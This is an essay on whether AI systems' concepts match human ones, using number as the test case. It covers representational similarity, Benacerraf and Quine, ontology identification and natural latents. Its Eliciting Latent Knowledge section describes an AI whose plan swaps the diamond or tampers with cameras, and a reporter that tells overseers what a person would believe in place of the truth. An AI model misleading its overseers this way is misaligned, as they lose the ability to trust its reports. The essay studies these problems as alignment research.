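# Should AI Systems' Concepts Be Expected to Match Human Ones? The Evidence from Number

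## What it means for an AI's concept to match a human one

A concept is a way of grouping or distinguishing things that a mind or a model can reuse across many situations. People have concepts of cats, debts and prime numbers. AI systems that learn from data also come to treat some things alike and others differently, but how far their groupings coincide with human ones is an open question. The question matters for AI safety because some plans for controlling such systems depend on ontology identification, which means finding how an AI system represents the things humans care about. It also bears on the older philosophical problem of how much of the way people divide up the world comes from the world and how much from people themselves.

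Number is a good test case because psychologists and anthropologists have compared number concepts across many languages and cultures, and computer scientists have measured in detail how language models (AI systems trained to predict text) represent numbers. There is also little dispute about the right answers in arithmetic, unlike questions about fairness or harm.

Whether an English speaker, a speaker of a language with no word for twelve, and a language model all have the same concept of twelve depends on what has to be the same. The English speaker has a word for twelve, knows that it follows eleven, can count out twelve eggs, and can tell at once that twelve is more than seven. The speaker without the word can see that a heap of twelve nuts is bigger than a heap of six, and can pair the nuts one by one with sticks, but has no ready label to distinguish twelve nuts from eleven next week.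 A language model trained only on text has never encountered a physical heap of nuts. It receives the word "twelve" or the digits "12", split into units called tokens, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* that a string such as 911 can be a number or just a row of characters, depending on context.

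### Kinds of number and ways of looking inside a network

The word "number" can refer to several different things. Numerosity is how many items someone perceives in a collection without counting. Approximate number is a graded sense of quantity that becomes less precise as the quantity grows. Exact number distinguishes 37 from 38 as definitely as 1 from 2. A numeral system is the set of words or signs that a community uses for exact numbers, built on a base such as ten, twenty or sixty. A speaker without a word for twelve lacks a numeral but may still have a sense of numerosity. Whether exact number can exist without numerals is a question for experiment.

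Educated adults have both an approximate and an exact grasp of number, and the approximate one affects their judgments even when they work with digits. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) lists three effects that psychologists find when people judge which of two numbers is larger. People are faster when the numbers are further apart (1 against 9 is quicker than 1 against 2), when the numbers are small (1 against 2 is quicker than 8 against 9), and when the ratio between them is larger. Weber's law describes this kind of sensitivity, in which the smallest difference a person can notice is a fixed fraction of the quantity. If the fraction is 0.20, a person can just tell 10 from 12, or 100 from 120. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) gives 0.10 to 0.25 as the usual human range for number.

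A neural network holds its information in activations, the values its units take while processing an input. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer every token has its own vector, or ordered list, of activations. The version of Meta's Llama 3 that Cacioli studied has 32 layers, and each vector has 4,096 entries. The vector for "12" at a given layer is the model's representation of twelve at that point, and it can be treated as a position in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Numbers whose vectors lie close together have similar representations at that layer.

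A probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to such vectors to predict a chosen property. The usual kind is linear, which means it multiplies each entry of the vector h by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, so that w·h + b predicts, say, the logarithm of the number. Success shows that the vectors contain the information in an accessible form, but not that the model uses it. With few examples, a good fit may not show even that the information is there. Cacioli had 26 numbers and 4,096 adjustable weights, so the probe was bound to fit perfectly at every layer, and it did. Researchers therefore need to test a probe on examples they didn't use to fit it, or check it by other means.

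Causal intervention goes further by changing the internal representation and checking whether the model's answer changes as predicted. For instance, a researcher might push the vector along the direction that a probe has identified with size. A good experiment also pushes the vector in random directions, because almost any large enough disturbance will change the output somehow. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares this work with neuroscience, where interventions also uncover mechanisms that can't be seen from input and output patterns.

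### Four grades of match

Two systems match in use if they apply a concept to the same cases and draw the same conclusions with it. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, describes having a concept in a similar way, as being able to decide fairly competently what falls under it and to perform the tasks that go with it. On this view, a child has learned addition if she can correctly solve moderately difficult sums she has never seen before. She may also have learned it only in part and fail with negative numbers. The weakness of this test is that it covers only the cases tried. Freiesleben gives the example of an image classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Such a system agrees with people on ordinary photographs but mistakes a husky in the snow for a wolf.

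Two systems' number concepts match in structure if the distances among one system's representations of 1, 2, 3 and so on are proportional to the distances among the other's, so that one arrangement could be rotated, shifted and rescaled to fit the other. Concepts can match in use without matching in structure. A pocket calculator that stores numbers in binary holds seven as 0111, eight as 1000 and twelve as 1100, so eight differs from seven in all four places but from twelve in only one. The calculator still compares numbers correctly, and its behaviour would not reveal that it represents eight as closer to twelve than to seven.

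A match in mechanism requires that the same internal features have the same effects. Freiesleben's definition of representation provides a test for this. It requires that some part of the model become active when the concept applies, and that removing or altering that part remove or change the concept's effect on the model's predictions. Since a person and a network don't have the same cells, "the same feature" here means features that respond to the same property and whose loss would damage the same abilities.

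Cacioli's experiment illustrates how a model's concept can match a human one in structure without matching it in mechanism. In two small open models, Llama 3 and Mistral, the distances between the vectors for numbers followed a logarithmic pattern like the one psychologists attribute to people, most strongly in the later layers. Cacioli then pushed the vectors along the direction that represents size while the models compared quantities. In an early layer of Llama, where the pattern was weaker, this shifted the answers about four times as much as a push in a random direction, but only 1.2 times as much in the late layer where the pattern was strongest. Cacioli concedes that the late layer may still use size in some way that a push along one straight line cannot disturb, but the logarithmic pattern alone is not evidence that the model uses it to compare numbers.

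A model can also have the structure but not use it, or not use it reliably. Mistral had the same logarithmic arrangement of numbers as Llama, but on one set of simple digit comparisons Llama was right 99.9% of the time and Mistral 50.0%, because Mistral kept favouring one answer position. Both models scored close to perfect on the digit comparisons in another part of the study, so Cacioli's conclusion that Mistral failed to use the geometry seems too strong. It is safer to conclude that the arrangement of the numbers did not determine which form of the question a model would answer correctly.

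The loosest kind of match is translatability, which requires only a rule, perhaps a long one, that turns every statement in one system's terms into a statement in the other's that is true in the same circumstances. For example, a creature could store each number as a list of how many times each prime divides it. Twelve is 2 × 2 × 3, so it becomes (2, 1); thirteen is the sixth prime, so it becomes (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The creature multiplies easily by adding lists, but it has to work hard to find out whether thirteen is more than twelve, and it treats 24, or (3, 1), as the near neighbour of twelve. All its numbers can be translated into ours and back, even though it uses them differently, places different numbers close together, and processes them by a different mechanism.

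Translatability requires a suitable vocabulary but no particular internal mechanism. If the English speaker and the speaker without a word for twelve share the same perceptual machinery for approximate number, so that an injury to it would impair both people's comparisons in the same way, they match in mechanism for judging which heap is larger. But "exactly twelve nuts" can't be translated into the second language unless its speakers create an expression for it. Meeting one of the four grades therefore doesn't guarantee meeting the others. Someone who claims that a model "has our concept of number" has to specify in which of these respects, because evidence for one may not bear on the others.

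### How structure is compared

It is hard to compare a brain with a network, or two networks with each other, because their parts do not correspond. No unit in Llama, for example, is the counterpart of a particular neuron. Representational similarity analysis avoids this problem by measuring the distances between items within each system and then comparing those distances across systems. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* describes a square table with the same items along the top and down the side. Each cell holds the dissimilarity between the patterns of activity for two items, and the diagonal is zero. Researchers make one table for each system and correlate the two. The review article *Representational geometry* stresses that they can do this without first matching the parts of the systems. The distances can also come from behaviour. Marjieh and colleagues asked language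 models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999, which gave them a table without examining the models' internal activity.

If xᵢ is a system's vector for item i, the table has entries D(i, j) = distance(xᵢ, xⱼ). With n items there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so Cacioli's 26 numbers gave 325 distances. The usual comparison is a rank correlation, which is 1 if both tables put all the pairs in the same order from closest to furthest, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Each number appears in many pairs, so the distances are not independent, and an ordinary significance test would overstate the correlation's significance. Cacioli instead shuffled the labels of the numbers 10,000 times to see how high the correlation gets by chance.

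Procrustes analysis tries to lay one arrangement directly over the other. Let X and Y be tables with one row per number, each row holding that number's vector. The method looks for the scaling s, rotation R and shift t that bring X as close as possible to Y, and measures what is left over:

M² = min ‖ sXR + 1tᵀ − Y ‖²

Here 1 is a column of ones, which applies the same shift to every row, and the double bars mean the sum of the squared remaining differences. The result is the Procrustes disparity. It is zero if the two arrangements have exactly the same shape, and it cannot exceed 1 if both are first scaled to the same overall size.

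We can see what these measures respond to by placing the numbers 1 to 9 in three ways: evenly along a line, along a line at their natural logarithms, and in order around a circle divided into ten equal steps. The distance between a and b is |a − b| on the even line, |ln a − ln b| on the logarithmic line, and the number of steps the shorter way around on the circle.

| Pair | Even line | Logarithmic line | Ten-step circle |
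|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 8 and 9 | 1 | 0.12 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 1.10 | 2 |
| 1 and 9 | 8 | 2.20 | 2 |

On the even line 1–2 and 8–9 are the same distance apart. On the logarithmic line the gap between 8 and 9 has shrunk to about a sixth of the gap between 1 and 2, which is the pattern one would expect behind the human difficulty with larger numbers. On the circle 9 is as near to 1 as 3 is. Circular features are nothing exotic; the vision study *Mapping the dynamics of visual feature coding* had to treat the orientation of a striped pattern in the same manner, because a pattern tilted at 22.5 degrees is as close to one at 157.5 as to one at 67.5. All three arrangements encode the same nine numbers. Each number has its own place in each of them, and anyone with the key could read it off without error. (The circle would fail at 11, which lands on top of 1, so a system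 that uses circles for larger numbers needs something else besides.)

How alike are the three? A direct calculation gives the following, with all arrangements brought to the same size for the disparity.

| Comparison, numbers 1 to 9 | Rank correlation of distances | Procrustes disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Even line and logarithmic line | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| Even line and circle | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Logarithmic line and circle | 0.68 | 0.61 |

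Bending the line into a ring lowers the rank correlation hardly more than compressing one end of it, because only six of the 36 pairs, those more than five apart, come closer together. Procrustes analysis, by contrast, lays the whole ring over the line and shows a large misfit. A correlation above 0.8 between two systems' number tables is therefore compatible with arrangements that most people would call quite different in kind, and it has to be compared with what rival arrangements would have scored. This is why Cacioli fitted both linear and logarithmic distances to the same data to see which did better. Even the better fit describes only a pattern of distances and does not mean that the model stores logarithms. As Cacioli points out, any smooth compression of the larger numbers would give much the same correlations.

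Hu and colleagues compared language models' representations of the numbers 1 to 9 across different tasks and found an average disparity of about 0.010, against 0.077 to 0.273 when they shuffled the numbers. This is strong evidence that the arrangement is stable, but it doesn't show that the arrangement resembles the human one, because the comparison includes only language models. Their evidence for that resemblance is a separate set of patterns in the models that resemble the human distance, size and ratio effects.

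### Whether structure is all there is to match

Perhaps the differences among the three arrangements don't matter, since all three are arrangements of the same numbers. A well-known argument in the philosophy of mathematics, from Benacerraf's *What Numbers Could Not Be* (1965), suggests this. Benacerraf imagines two boys, Ernie and Johnny, who learn set theory before they learn to count. Their fathers then tell them which sets the numbers are. Both start with 1 as the set whose only member is the empty set, { ∅ }. For Ernie, each further number is the set containing all the members of the previous number and that number itself, so 3 is { ∅, {∅}, {∅, {∅}} }. For Johnny, each further number is the set whose only member is the previous number, so 3 is { { {∅} } }. Both boys can prove the laws of arithmetic and count correctly, but they disagree about whether 3 is a member of 17. Ernie can prove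 that it is, since 3 is one of the seventeen members of his 17, and Johnny can prove that it is not, since the only member of his 17 is 16.

The two accounts cannot both be true, because they identify 3 with different sets. But nothing anyone does with numbers favours either boy's account, and the ordinary people they ask cannot settle the question. Benacerraf concludes that the number 3 is neither set, nor any other particular object. What matters about numbers is "the structure which they jointly exhibit". To be 3 is to come after 2 and before 4, and any object can have that position in a suitable series.

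Some philosophers deny that the tie is real. Steinhart, in *Why Numbers are Sets*, argues that Ernie's series, which mathematicians name after John von Neumann, is better. In it "less than" is the same as membership, the series extends smoothly to infinite numbers, and, if one starts from zero, each number is the set of all the numbers below it. Steinhart adds that any account of counting has to form those sets anyway, because to say that a collection has n members is to say that one can pair it off with the numbers below n. *Breaking the Tie* (Avron and Grabmayr 2023) also defends the von Neumann series, on the basis of mathematical practice. These are good reasons for a mathematician who wants to work with sets to pick Ernie's series. But they do little to show that a shopkeeper's twelve had twelve members all along, and the shopkeeper's concept is the one that matters for the question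 of matching.

If Benacerraf is right, two number concepts can match without involving the same inner objects. But "structure" in his sense is only the order of the numbers and what follows from it, which is much less than representational similarity analysis measures. An evenly spaced line, a logarithmic line, and a circle with a marked starting point all preserve that order, so they are equivalent for arithmetic. The distances between numbers reflect how a particular mind or model stores them, and help explain its speed and errors. A model could therefore have our numbers in Benacerraf's sense but arrange them in a geometry quite unlike ours.

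Benacerraf also requires more than geometry can provide. In the original paper, he argues that an account of number must explain counting, or how one uses the series to measure a collection, and that one must be able to work out in a finite number of steps which of two numbers is greater. He describes an infinite series that alternates between the code numbers of logically valid formulas and all the remaining numbers. The series has a first term, a second and so on, but no general procedure decides which formulas are valid, so nobody could recite it in order or use it to count. According to Steinhart, Benacerraf later gave up the requirement that the order be computable, which Steinhart thinks was a mistake. It seems right to keep the requirement for minds and machines, since a system gains little from an ordering it contains but cannot use. The late layers in Cacioli's experiment may be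 a mild example.

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine raised a more radical doubt, which threatens even translatability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* sets out the argument. A linguist hears a speaker of a completely unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past, and writes down "rabbit". A second linguist writes "undetached rabbit part". Whenever a rabbit is in view, so is a rabbit part, so the speaker's yes and no fit both dictionaries. Pointing to an ear and then to a foot and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one doesn't settle the question. The words that the first linguist translates as "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as", in which case a yes would again fit both translations. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which dictionary is correct, not even one that the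 linguists are unable to discover.

The trick works on numerals as well. A translator could take each numeral to name the next number up, so that "twelve" means 13, while taking "plus" to mean "add, then subtract one" and "there are n" to mean "there are one fewer than n". "Seven plus five is twelve" then means that 8 plus 6, less one, is 13, which is true. "There are twelve eggs" means that there are one fewer than 13, which is still true of a dozen. Every sentence keeps its truth value, even though the numerals, "plus" and "there are" have all changed meaning.

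Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor resisted Quine's argument by trying to improve the pointing test so that the odd translations would fail it. *Gavagai again* (Williams 2008) treats the debate over their counterexamples, and over attempts to patch Quine's claim against them, as unfinished. Noam Chomsky objected that Quine had found nothing special about translation, since evidence always leaves several theories open, even in physics, and nobody infers from this that there are no facts about tables. Quine replied that translation stays open even after all the physical facts are settled. His reply depends on counting only speakers' behavior in observable circumstances as relevant to meaning, so anyone who thinks that inner workings also count need not accept it. A network's inner workings can be inspected. If a model's machinery for addition contains no step that subtracts one, that is some reason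 to prefer the ordinary reading of its numerals, though a translator could reinterpret the machinery as well.

Examining a network's internals does not entirely settle whether its concept matches a human one. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover the algorithm that a network carries out. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments in which its methods did not lead to a single answer. Several different circuits, or subsets of the network, reproduced the same behaviour, and one circuit allowed more than one interpretation. Several algorithms also passed tests of causal alignment with the same network. Whether two mechanisms match therefore depends on which of several workable descriptions the researcher chooses. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to avoid this problem by testing whether two models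 share an interpretation without first specifying it. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if all the ways of implementing them are equivalent. So far this is a method for comparing networks, and nobody has a comparable list of implementations for a human being.

Quine did not deny that people translate successfully. For practical reasons, they choose the reading that makes the speaker a sensible person who talks about rabbits. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* mentions a similar attitude towards networks, on which an explanation only has to predict what the model does or let people control it. This standard is reasonable for safety work and stricter than it sounds. For anyone who has to rely on a model, two readings of its "twelve" are interchangeable if they agree in every situation and under every intervention, but not if they agree only on the cases tried so far, as with the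 classifier that relied on the snow.

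## What ontology identification needs from an AI's concepts

People who rely on an AI system often care about things they can't check for themselves. Ontology identification is the attempt to find where those things appear in the system's ontology, the set of concepts it uses to describe the world.

### What happens to a goal when the concepts change

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, illustrated the problem with the diamond maximiser, an imaginary AI with unlimited computing power that tries to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Arbital's wiki page *Ontology identification problem* describes two obstacles to defining this goal, which looks simple because diamond is carbon in which each atom bonds to four others. The programmers may not know what carbon atoms ultimately consist of. Or they may know this but not know how to find carbon in the AI's model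 of the world, which could be any computer program that predicts the AI's camera input.

Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. They require every hypothesis the AI considers to be a list of atoms, with the code 6 for carbon, and they tell it to maximize the number of 6s bonded to exactly four other 6s. When experiments reveal quantum effects, the AI can't conclude that atoms have parts, because none of its hypotheses allow that. The simplest hypothesis left is that a gigantic computer made of atoms is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the AI's camera. The AI would then try to make more diamond in the world containing that computer and place no value on diamonds in ours. A human chemist would instead conclude that carbon atoms had always been atoms with six protons in the nucleus. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and lists it as an open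 problem.

One commenter on the page objected that the difficulty comes from the toy example, because nobody would write a real AI's goals by hand in terms of atoms. A system that had learned from experience what "diamond" refers to could keep learning as its understanding of physics improved. This seems right, but whether it works depends on what the system has learned to call a diamond.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) treats the problem more formally. An agent faces an ontological crisis when it adopts a new ontology in which its old goal is no longer well defined. If U assigns a value to every state in the old ontology O₀, the agent needs a map φ that takes each state s of the new ontology O₁ back to an old state, or to probabilities over several old states. The value of s is then U(φ(s)), averaged over those probabilities. To choose φ, de Blanc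 ignores the states' labels and looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let either model be used in place of the other. If the agent translates a state into the other model, predicts an action's effect there and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same answer as it would by predicting the effect directly. The two models' predictions of what the agent will sense should also match.

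In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best map from ten runs of a search program matched the two end cells and the cells next to them with their old counterparts, and split the new middle cell about evenly between the two old inner cells. This preserved the agent's goal. But if the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell from the left, the same map would have valued the new middle cell about half as much as the correct cell. So even a very good map can distort a goal that depends on which of several similar states the agent is in.

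### The guarded diamond

De Blanc could write out both ontologies as small tables, but nobody has such a table for a trained network or a human being. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how people could still get truthful answers based on what a network has inferred about the world.

Their example is an AI that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI is built around a predictor, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches through many plans, people (or a model of their judgments) rate the predicted footage, and the AI carries out the plan whose footage looks best. A plan too complicated for anyone to follow might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond, and the predicted footage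 would look perfect. But to predict that footage correctly, the predictor presumably had to account for the tampering, so information about it should be somewhere inside the network.

Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on scenes simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer truthfully about scenes they can't judge.

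To work out what the reporter might learn instead, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" supposes that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The predictor might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The human has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". One possible reporter, the direct translator, computes the human's variable from the predictor's. It searches the points for the diamond and reports which of the human's values fits that location. Another possible reporter, the human simulator, takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor and works out what a person would conclude from them.

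Suppose the vault holds 40 diamonds, the predictor keeps track of all of them, and the owner wants to know how many are left. The direct translator answers n, the number of diamonds in the vault, while the human simulator answers h, the number a person would arrive at by watching the footage.

| What happens | n | h |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 40 |
| A thief openly takes three | 37 | 37 |
| A thief openly takes two, and the person miscounts | 38 | 37 |
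| A thief secretly swaps three for glass | 37 | 40 |
| A thief empties the vault and loops old footage | 0 | 40 |

The owner wants n but can only supply h as the training label. If the loss is the average of (answer − h)², the human simulator has zero loss on any training set. The direct translator also has zero loss if people count correctly, since n and h are then equal. But if people are off by one in 20 out of 1,000 scenes, the direct translator's loss is 0.02. More careful counting can reduce that loss, but the direct translator can at best match the human simulator.

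Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so the human simulator is a problem for them as long as nothing in the training rules it out. They don't claim that training would produce it, and they find it plausible at first sight that the most natural way to answer is to translate what the predictor has already computed.

Better data helps only to a point. The owner could have people stage tricky thefts and label the scenes themselves, since a person who plans a theft knows more about it than someone watching. But a reporter could still get full marks by imitating a better observer, one who checks for every trick a person could think of. That reporter would go wrong only when the AI used a trick that depends on something no person understands, and the training set contains no such scenes because nobody could have staged them. AI assistants could first teach people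 more science, but the authors see no guarantee that people's understanding would keep up with what a network learns from data at the same cost.

They also consider penalising reporters for being complicated. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, whereas the direct translator only needs information about how the predictor stores a few facts. This works if the predictor represents the world as solid objects. But if it represents the world as molecules, atoms or fields, and the question is how many people are in the room, the translation is more complicated. It grows with every layer between the predictor's terms and ours, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so at some point imitation becomes the simpler option. A penalty on computing time looks more promising to them, because the direct translator can reuse work that the predictor has already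 done. However, imitating the human's reasoning may also take little computation on the training questions, as it certainly does for counting stones in a picture.

*ELK prize results*, from a contest the Alignment Research Center held for new ideas, describes a proposal to compare pairs of worlds with identical footage. In one world the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has stolen it and hacked the camera. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so one could reward reporters whose answers differ. But in the counting version, a reporter that answered 40 in one world and 12 in the other would also earn the reward, even if the true number in the second world was 37.

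### A short and faithful translation

Ontology identification needs more than a match with human use on every training scene, because the human simulator already achieves that. It also needs more than the presence of a human concept somewhere in the network. *Some thoughts on human abstractions*, an essay on this problem, gives the example of trees. A system that predicts what people say will benefit from modeling how people decide whether something is a tree, including when a good fake would fool them, but it has much less reason to form a concept of what is actually a tree. A researcher who looked inside the predictor for "the number of diamonds" might likewise find h clearly represented and mistake it for n.

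Ontology identification doesn't require full likeness, though full likeness would make the task easy. If the predictor arranged its counts as people do and used them through comparable mechanisms, researchers would know what to look for and could check it by intervention. Suppose instead that the predictor, like the creature in the previous section, stores each count as the powers in its prime factorization, so that 40, or 2 × 2 × 2 × 5, becomes (3, 0, 1). The whole translation is then "raise each prime to the power listed and multiply", which would give the owner every count exactly.

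The owner therefore needs a translation of the AI's concepts into human ones that is both faithful and short. A faithful translation gives the true count even where a person would be fooled. The translation must also be short enough for training to find it, or for a researcher to recognise it, from examples that people can check. A list of every possible arrangement of atoms in the vault, with the number of diamonds beside each, would be faithful but too long to be useful.

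The AI must also have something to translate. A predictor that tracked only the total weight of stones of different sizes could predict the camera footage well enough for many purposes without determining how many stones there were. The tree essay compares the hardest case to a person in a room with a computer that simulates the world molecule by molecule. The person may understand the question exactly and still need to do a lot of work to extract the answer from the simulation.

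Faithfulness is defined only where the question has a definite answer. If a thief splits one of the 40 diamonds in two, the owner has to decide whether there are now 41. Arbital raises the same issue for carbon-14, which bonds like ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons. It argues that such decisions depend on what people value about the thing in question. Christiano and colleagues set borderline cases aside and ask only that the reporter never give a clearly wrong answer to an unambiguous question when the predictor has the right one.

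### Natural abstractions and natural latents

Whether short translations exist may depend on the world as well as on the network. In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth, who proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, divides it into three claims: very different agents will arrive at similar abstractions, or summaries of the world; humans mostly use these same abstractions; and the abstractions mostly consist of information that remains relevant at a distance. A water bottle contains around 10²³ particles or more, but six numbers give its position and orientation. Noise wipes out nearly all other information about the particles before it can affect anything across the room.

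Wentworth also points to how children learn words. There are 2^1,000,000 possible million-bit images, and a learner who considered every way of sorting them into apples and non-apples would need about 2^1,000,000 labelled examples. A child needs only one or two, so children must start with a short list of candidate concepts. This is good evidence that people share such a list, but weaker evidence that the list comes from the world, since children also share a kind of brain that no AI has.

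Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when translation is guaranteed to be possible. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe two things, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the observations by means of a latent, a variable that the agent infers rather than observes. Alice's latent Λ is a natural latent if it satisfies two conditions:

Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

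Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0

Mediation means neither observation helps predict the other once Λ is known. Redundancy means either observation alone is enough to work out Λ. H is entropy, a measure of the remaining uncertainty. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy.

Suppose a tray holds one, two, three or four diamonds with equal probability. X₁ is a photograph of the tray. X₂ is a slip printed by a diamond tester, showing how many stones conduct heat as diamond does and the tester's battery level. Alice's latent is the number of diamonds, which carries two bits. Anyone can get this number from either the photograph or the slip alone, so redundancy holds. Once someone knows the number, the lighting in the photograph doesn't help them guess the battery level, so mediation holds as well.

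Bob may use other concepts, such as the list of prime factors or the number of diamonds together with the lighting, and either would determine Alice's number. Using only "few" (one or two) and "many" (three or four) would not be enough. Among the trays with many diamonds, a photograph of three still predicts a slip that reads three, so one bit of connection between the observations remains unexplained, and Bob's latent fails the mediation condition.

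The theorem generalises this. Suppose Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the observations. If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent Bob might use that also mediates between X₁ and X₂. The proof rests on the idea that anything one can work out from either observation alone is information the two share. Bob's latent must contain all the shared information, because otherwise the observations would still be dependent once his latent was known. Conversely, if Alice's latent mediates but isn't redundant, some permitted choice of Bob's latent will not determine it.

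The result still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side comes up more often in each. The majority side is nearly always the same in both batches, and seeing one batch leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the majority side in the other. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves an average uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits about the majority side.

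The guarantee no longer holds if a thief can reach the diamond tray. Suppose that one time in ten someone swaps a diamond for a piece of glass that looks the same in the photograph. The photograph now leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the number of real diamonds, so that number is no longer redundant. Bob may now use "the number of stones in the picture" as his latent, which is the human simulator's concept. It still mediates, because the rest of the photograph has no bearing on the slip, but it does not determine the number of diamonds. Wentworth and Lorell prove the converse in the same way, by letting Bob take one of the observations as the latent. The count thus loses its guarantee when someone tampers with the picture, which is when the owner most needs it. The predictor in the vault may well still contain the true count, but this theorem does not ensure it. Adding a second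 reliable instrument could restore the guarantee for that pair of instruments, but the guarantee would fail again if a plan fooled one of them.

The theorem also assumes that the agents divide the world into the same X₁ and X₂, and that a natural latent exists, which it often doesn't, even approximately. Nor does the theorem limit how long the function relating the agents' variables can be. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth mentions that a system could encrypt everything on the way in, decrypt it on the way out and still behave optimally. Its internal variables would determine ours, but only someone with the key could recover ours from them. Wentworth hopes that selection for robust strategies during training makes such systems rare, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

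In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, Wentworth and Lorell test the conditions on real data, a standard set of four measurements from each of about 150 iris flowers. They ran one clustering program twice from different starting points and compared the groups it found. Each run's labels carried about 1.57 bits of information, and knowing one run's labels left about 0.22 bits of uncertainty about the other's, below the limits of 0.37 and 0.44 bits they had calculated. But those limits don't account for the somewhat different predictions the two runs made about new flowers, which Wentworth and Lorell did not yet know how to handle. Two runs of one program on the same flowers are also much more alike than a person and a language model.

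### How much convergence to expect

John Maxwell distinguishes a stronger and a weaker version of the hypothesis. The stronger, the unique abstraction hypothesis, is that there is one natural set of abstractions, which both humans and AI systems will settle on. The weaker, the useful abstraction hypothesis, is that so few abstractions are good for prediction that a capable AI will probably have ours among its own. For a tray of diamonds, these might include the exact count, the total weight and a rough impression of size. The fact that different cultures chose different concepts is stronger evidence against the unique version than against the useful one. The vault's owner needs only the useful version to be true, because it does no harm if the predictor tracks weight as well as the count.

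Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, expects most human concepts to have faithful and fairly short translations into a powerful AI's terms, but thinks there is perhaps a 10 to 20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right that they don't. In that case, Wentworth argues, an AI could not robustly follow instructions, because it could not represent what the words meant. If it cared about keeping humans around, it would care about its own category of "humans" and might replace us with something that fitted the category but needed fewer resources. Interpretability would yield only rough correlations that break down in new situations. Wentworth would then find a 99% chance of doom reasonable. That figure also depends on the assumption that people will build goal-seeking systems far more powerful than themselves, and a reader who doubts this can reject the figure and still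 accept the rest of the argument.

In a reply beneath the essay, the writer, apparently Yudkowsky, says he would not be surprised to find something like our concept of an electron in an AI, because electrons are part of the environment that both humans and AIs have to predict. He expects much larger differences in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them, such as "easy to understand" and, the writer claims, human values. If this is right, both sides predict that AI systems will share our number concepts, and finding that they do would not tell us whether they share our concept of harm. Another commenter answered that anything that predicts people well will need to represent their values. That may be so, but the AI could be representing what people would say or approve of, as with the human simulator's count.

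Some people expect powerful AI systems to converge with each other but not with us. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, on which different networks come to share a common representation as they improve, would fit both this view and Wentworth's. The systems might all find the same better way to model the world, much as physicists have all given up the indivisible atom. They could still predict how a human would describe a scene, but it would be hard to give them a human goal, or to get them to report their own conclusions rather than their predictions of ours. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem limits how far their concepts could diverge from ours. However advanced the shared model is, it must still determine any human concept that is a natural latent over things both sides predict alike.

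A network may also not have an ontology at all. The term suggests that a system first describes its input in a set of concepts and then reasons with that description. But each layer of a network transforms the output of the one before, so there may be no clear point where description ends and reasoning begins. Or there may be many places to draw the line, each yielding a different set of concepts. Christiano and colleagues concede that real networks will be messier than a Bayes net. They use the Bayes net as a minimum test because they think a method that fails there is unlikely to work in a messier case. They worry most about mismatches so untidy that a person would not recognise the network's categories as abstractions of any kind. But the direct translator needs only some computable route from the network's activations to the number of diamonds, not a tidy list of concepts. Researchers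 can investigate whether that route is short without first deciding what the network's ontology is.

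## People whose languages lack exact number words

Most languages have words for exact numbers well beyond ten, but a few have none, and others stop at about five. Psychologists have tested speakers of languages with few or no exact number words, and deaf adults who never learned any conventional language, to find out whether everyone has the concept of exactly twelve or only people who have learned to count.

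### The Pirahã

The Pirahã are hunter-gatherers who live along the Maici river in the Brazilian Amazon and speak almost only their own language. In *Numerical Cognition Without Words*, the psychologist Peter Gordon (2004) describes their number vocabulary as *hói* ("roughly one"), *hoí* ("two") and two words for "many". Gordon tested seven adults from two villages, though four of the men supplied most of the data. In the main tasks, he laid out up to ten objects and asked the participant to put down the same number of batteries.

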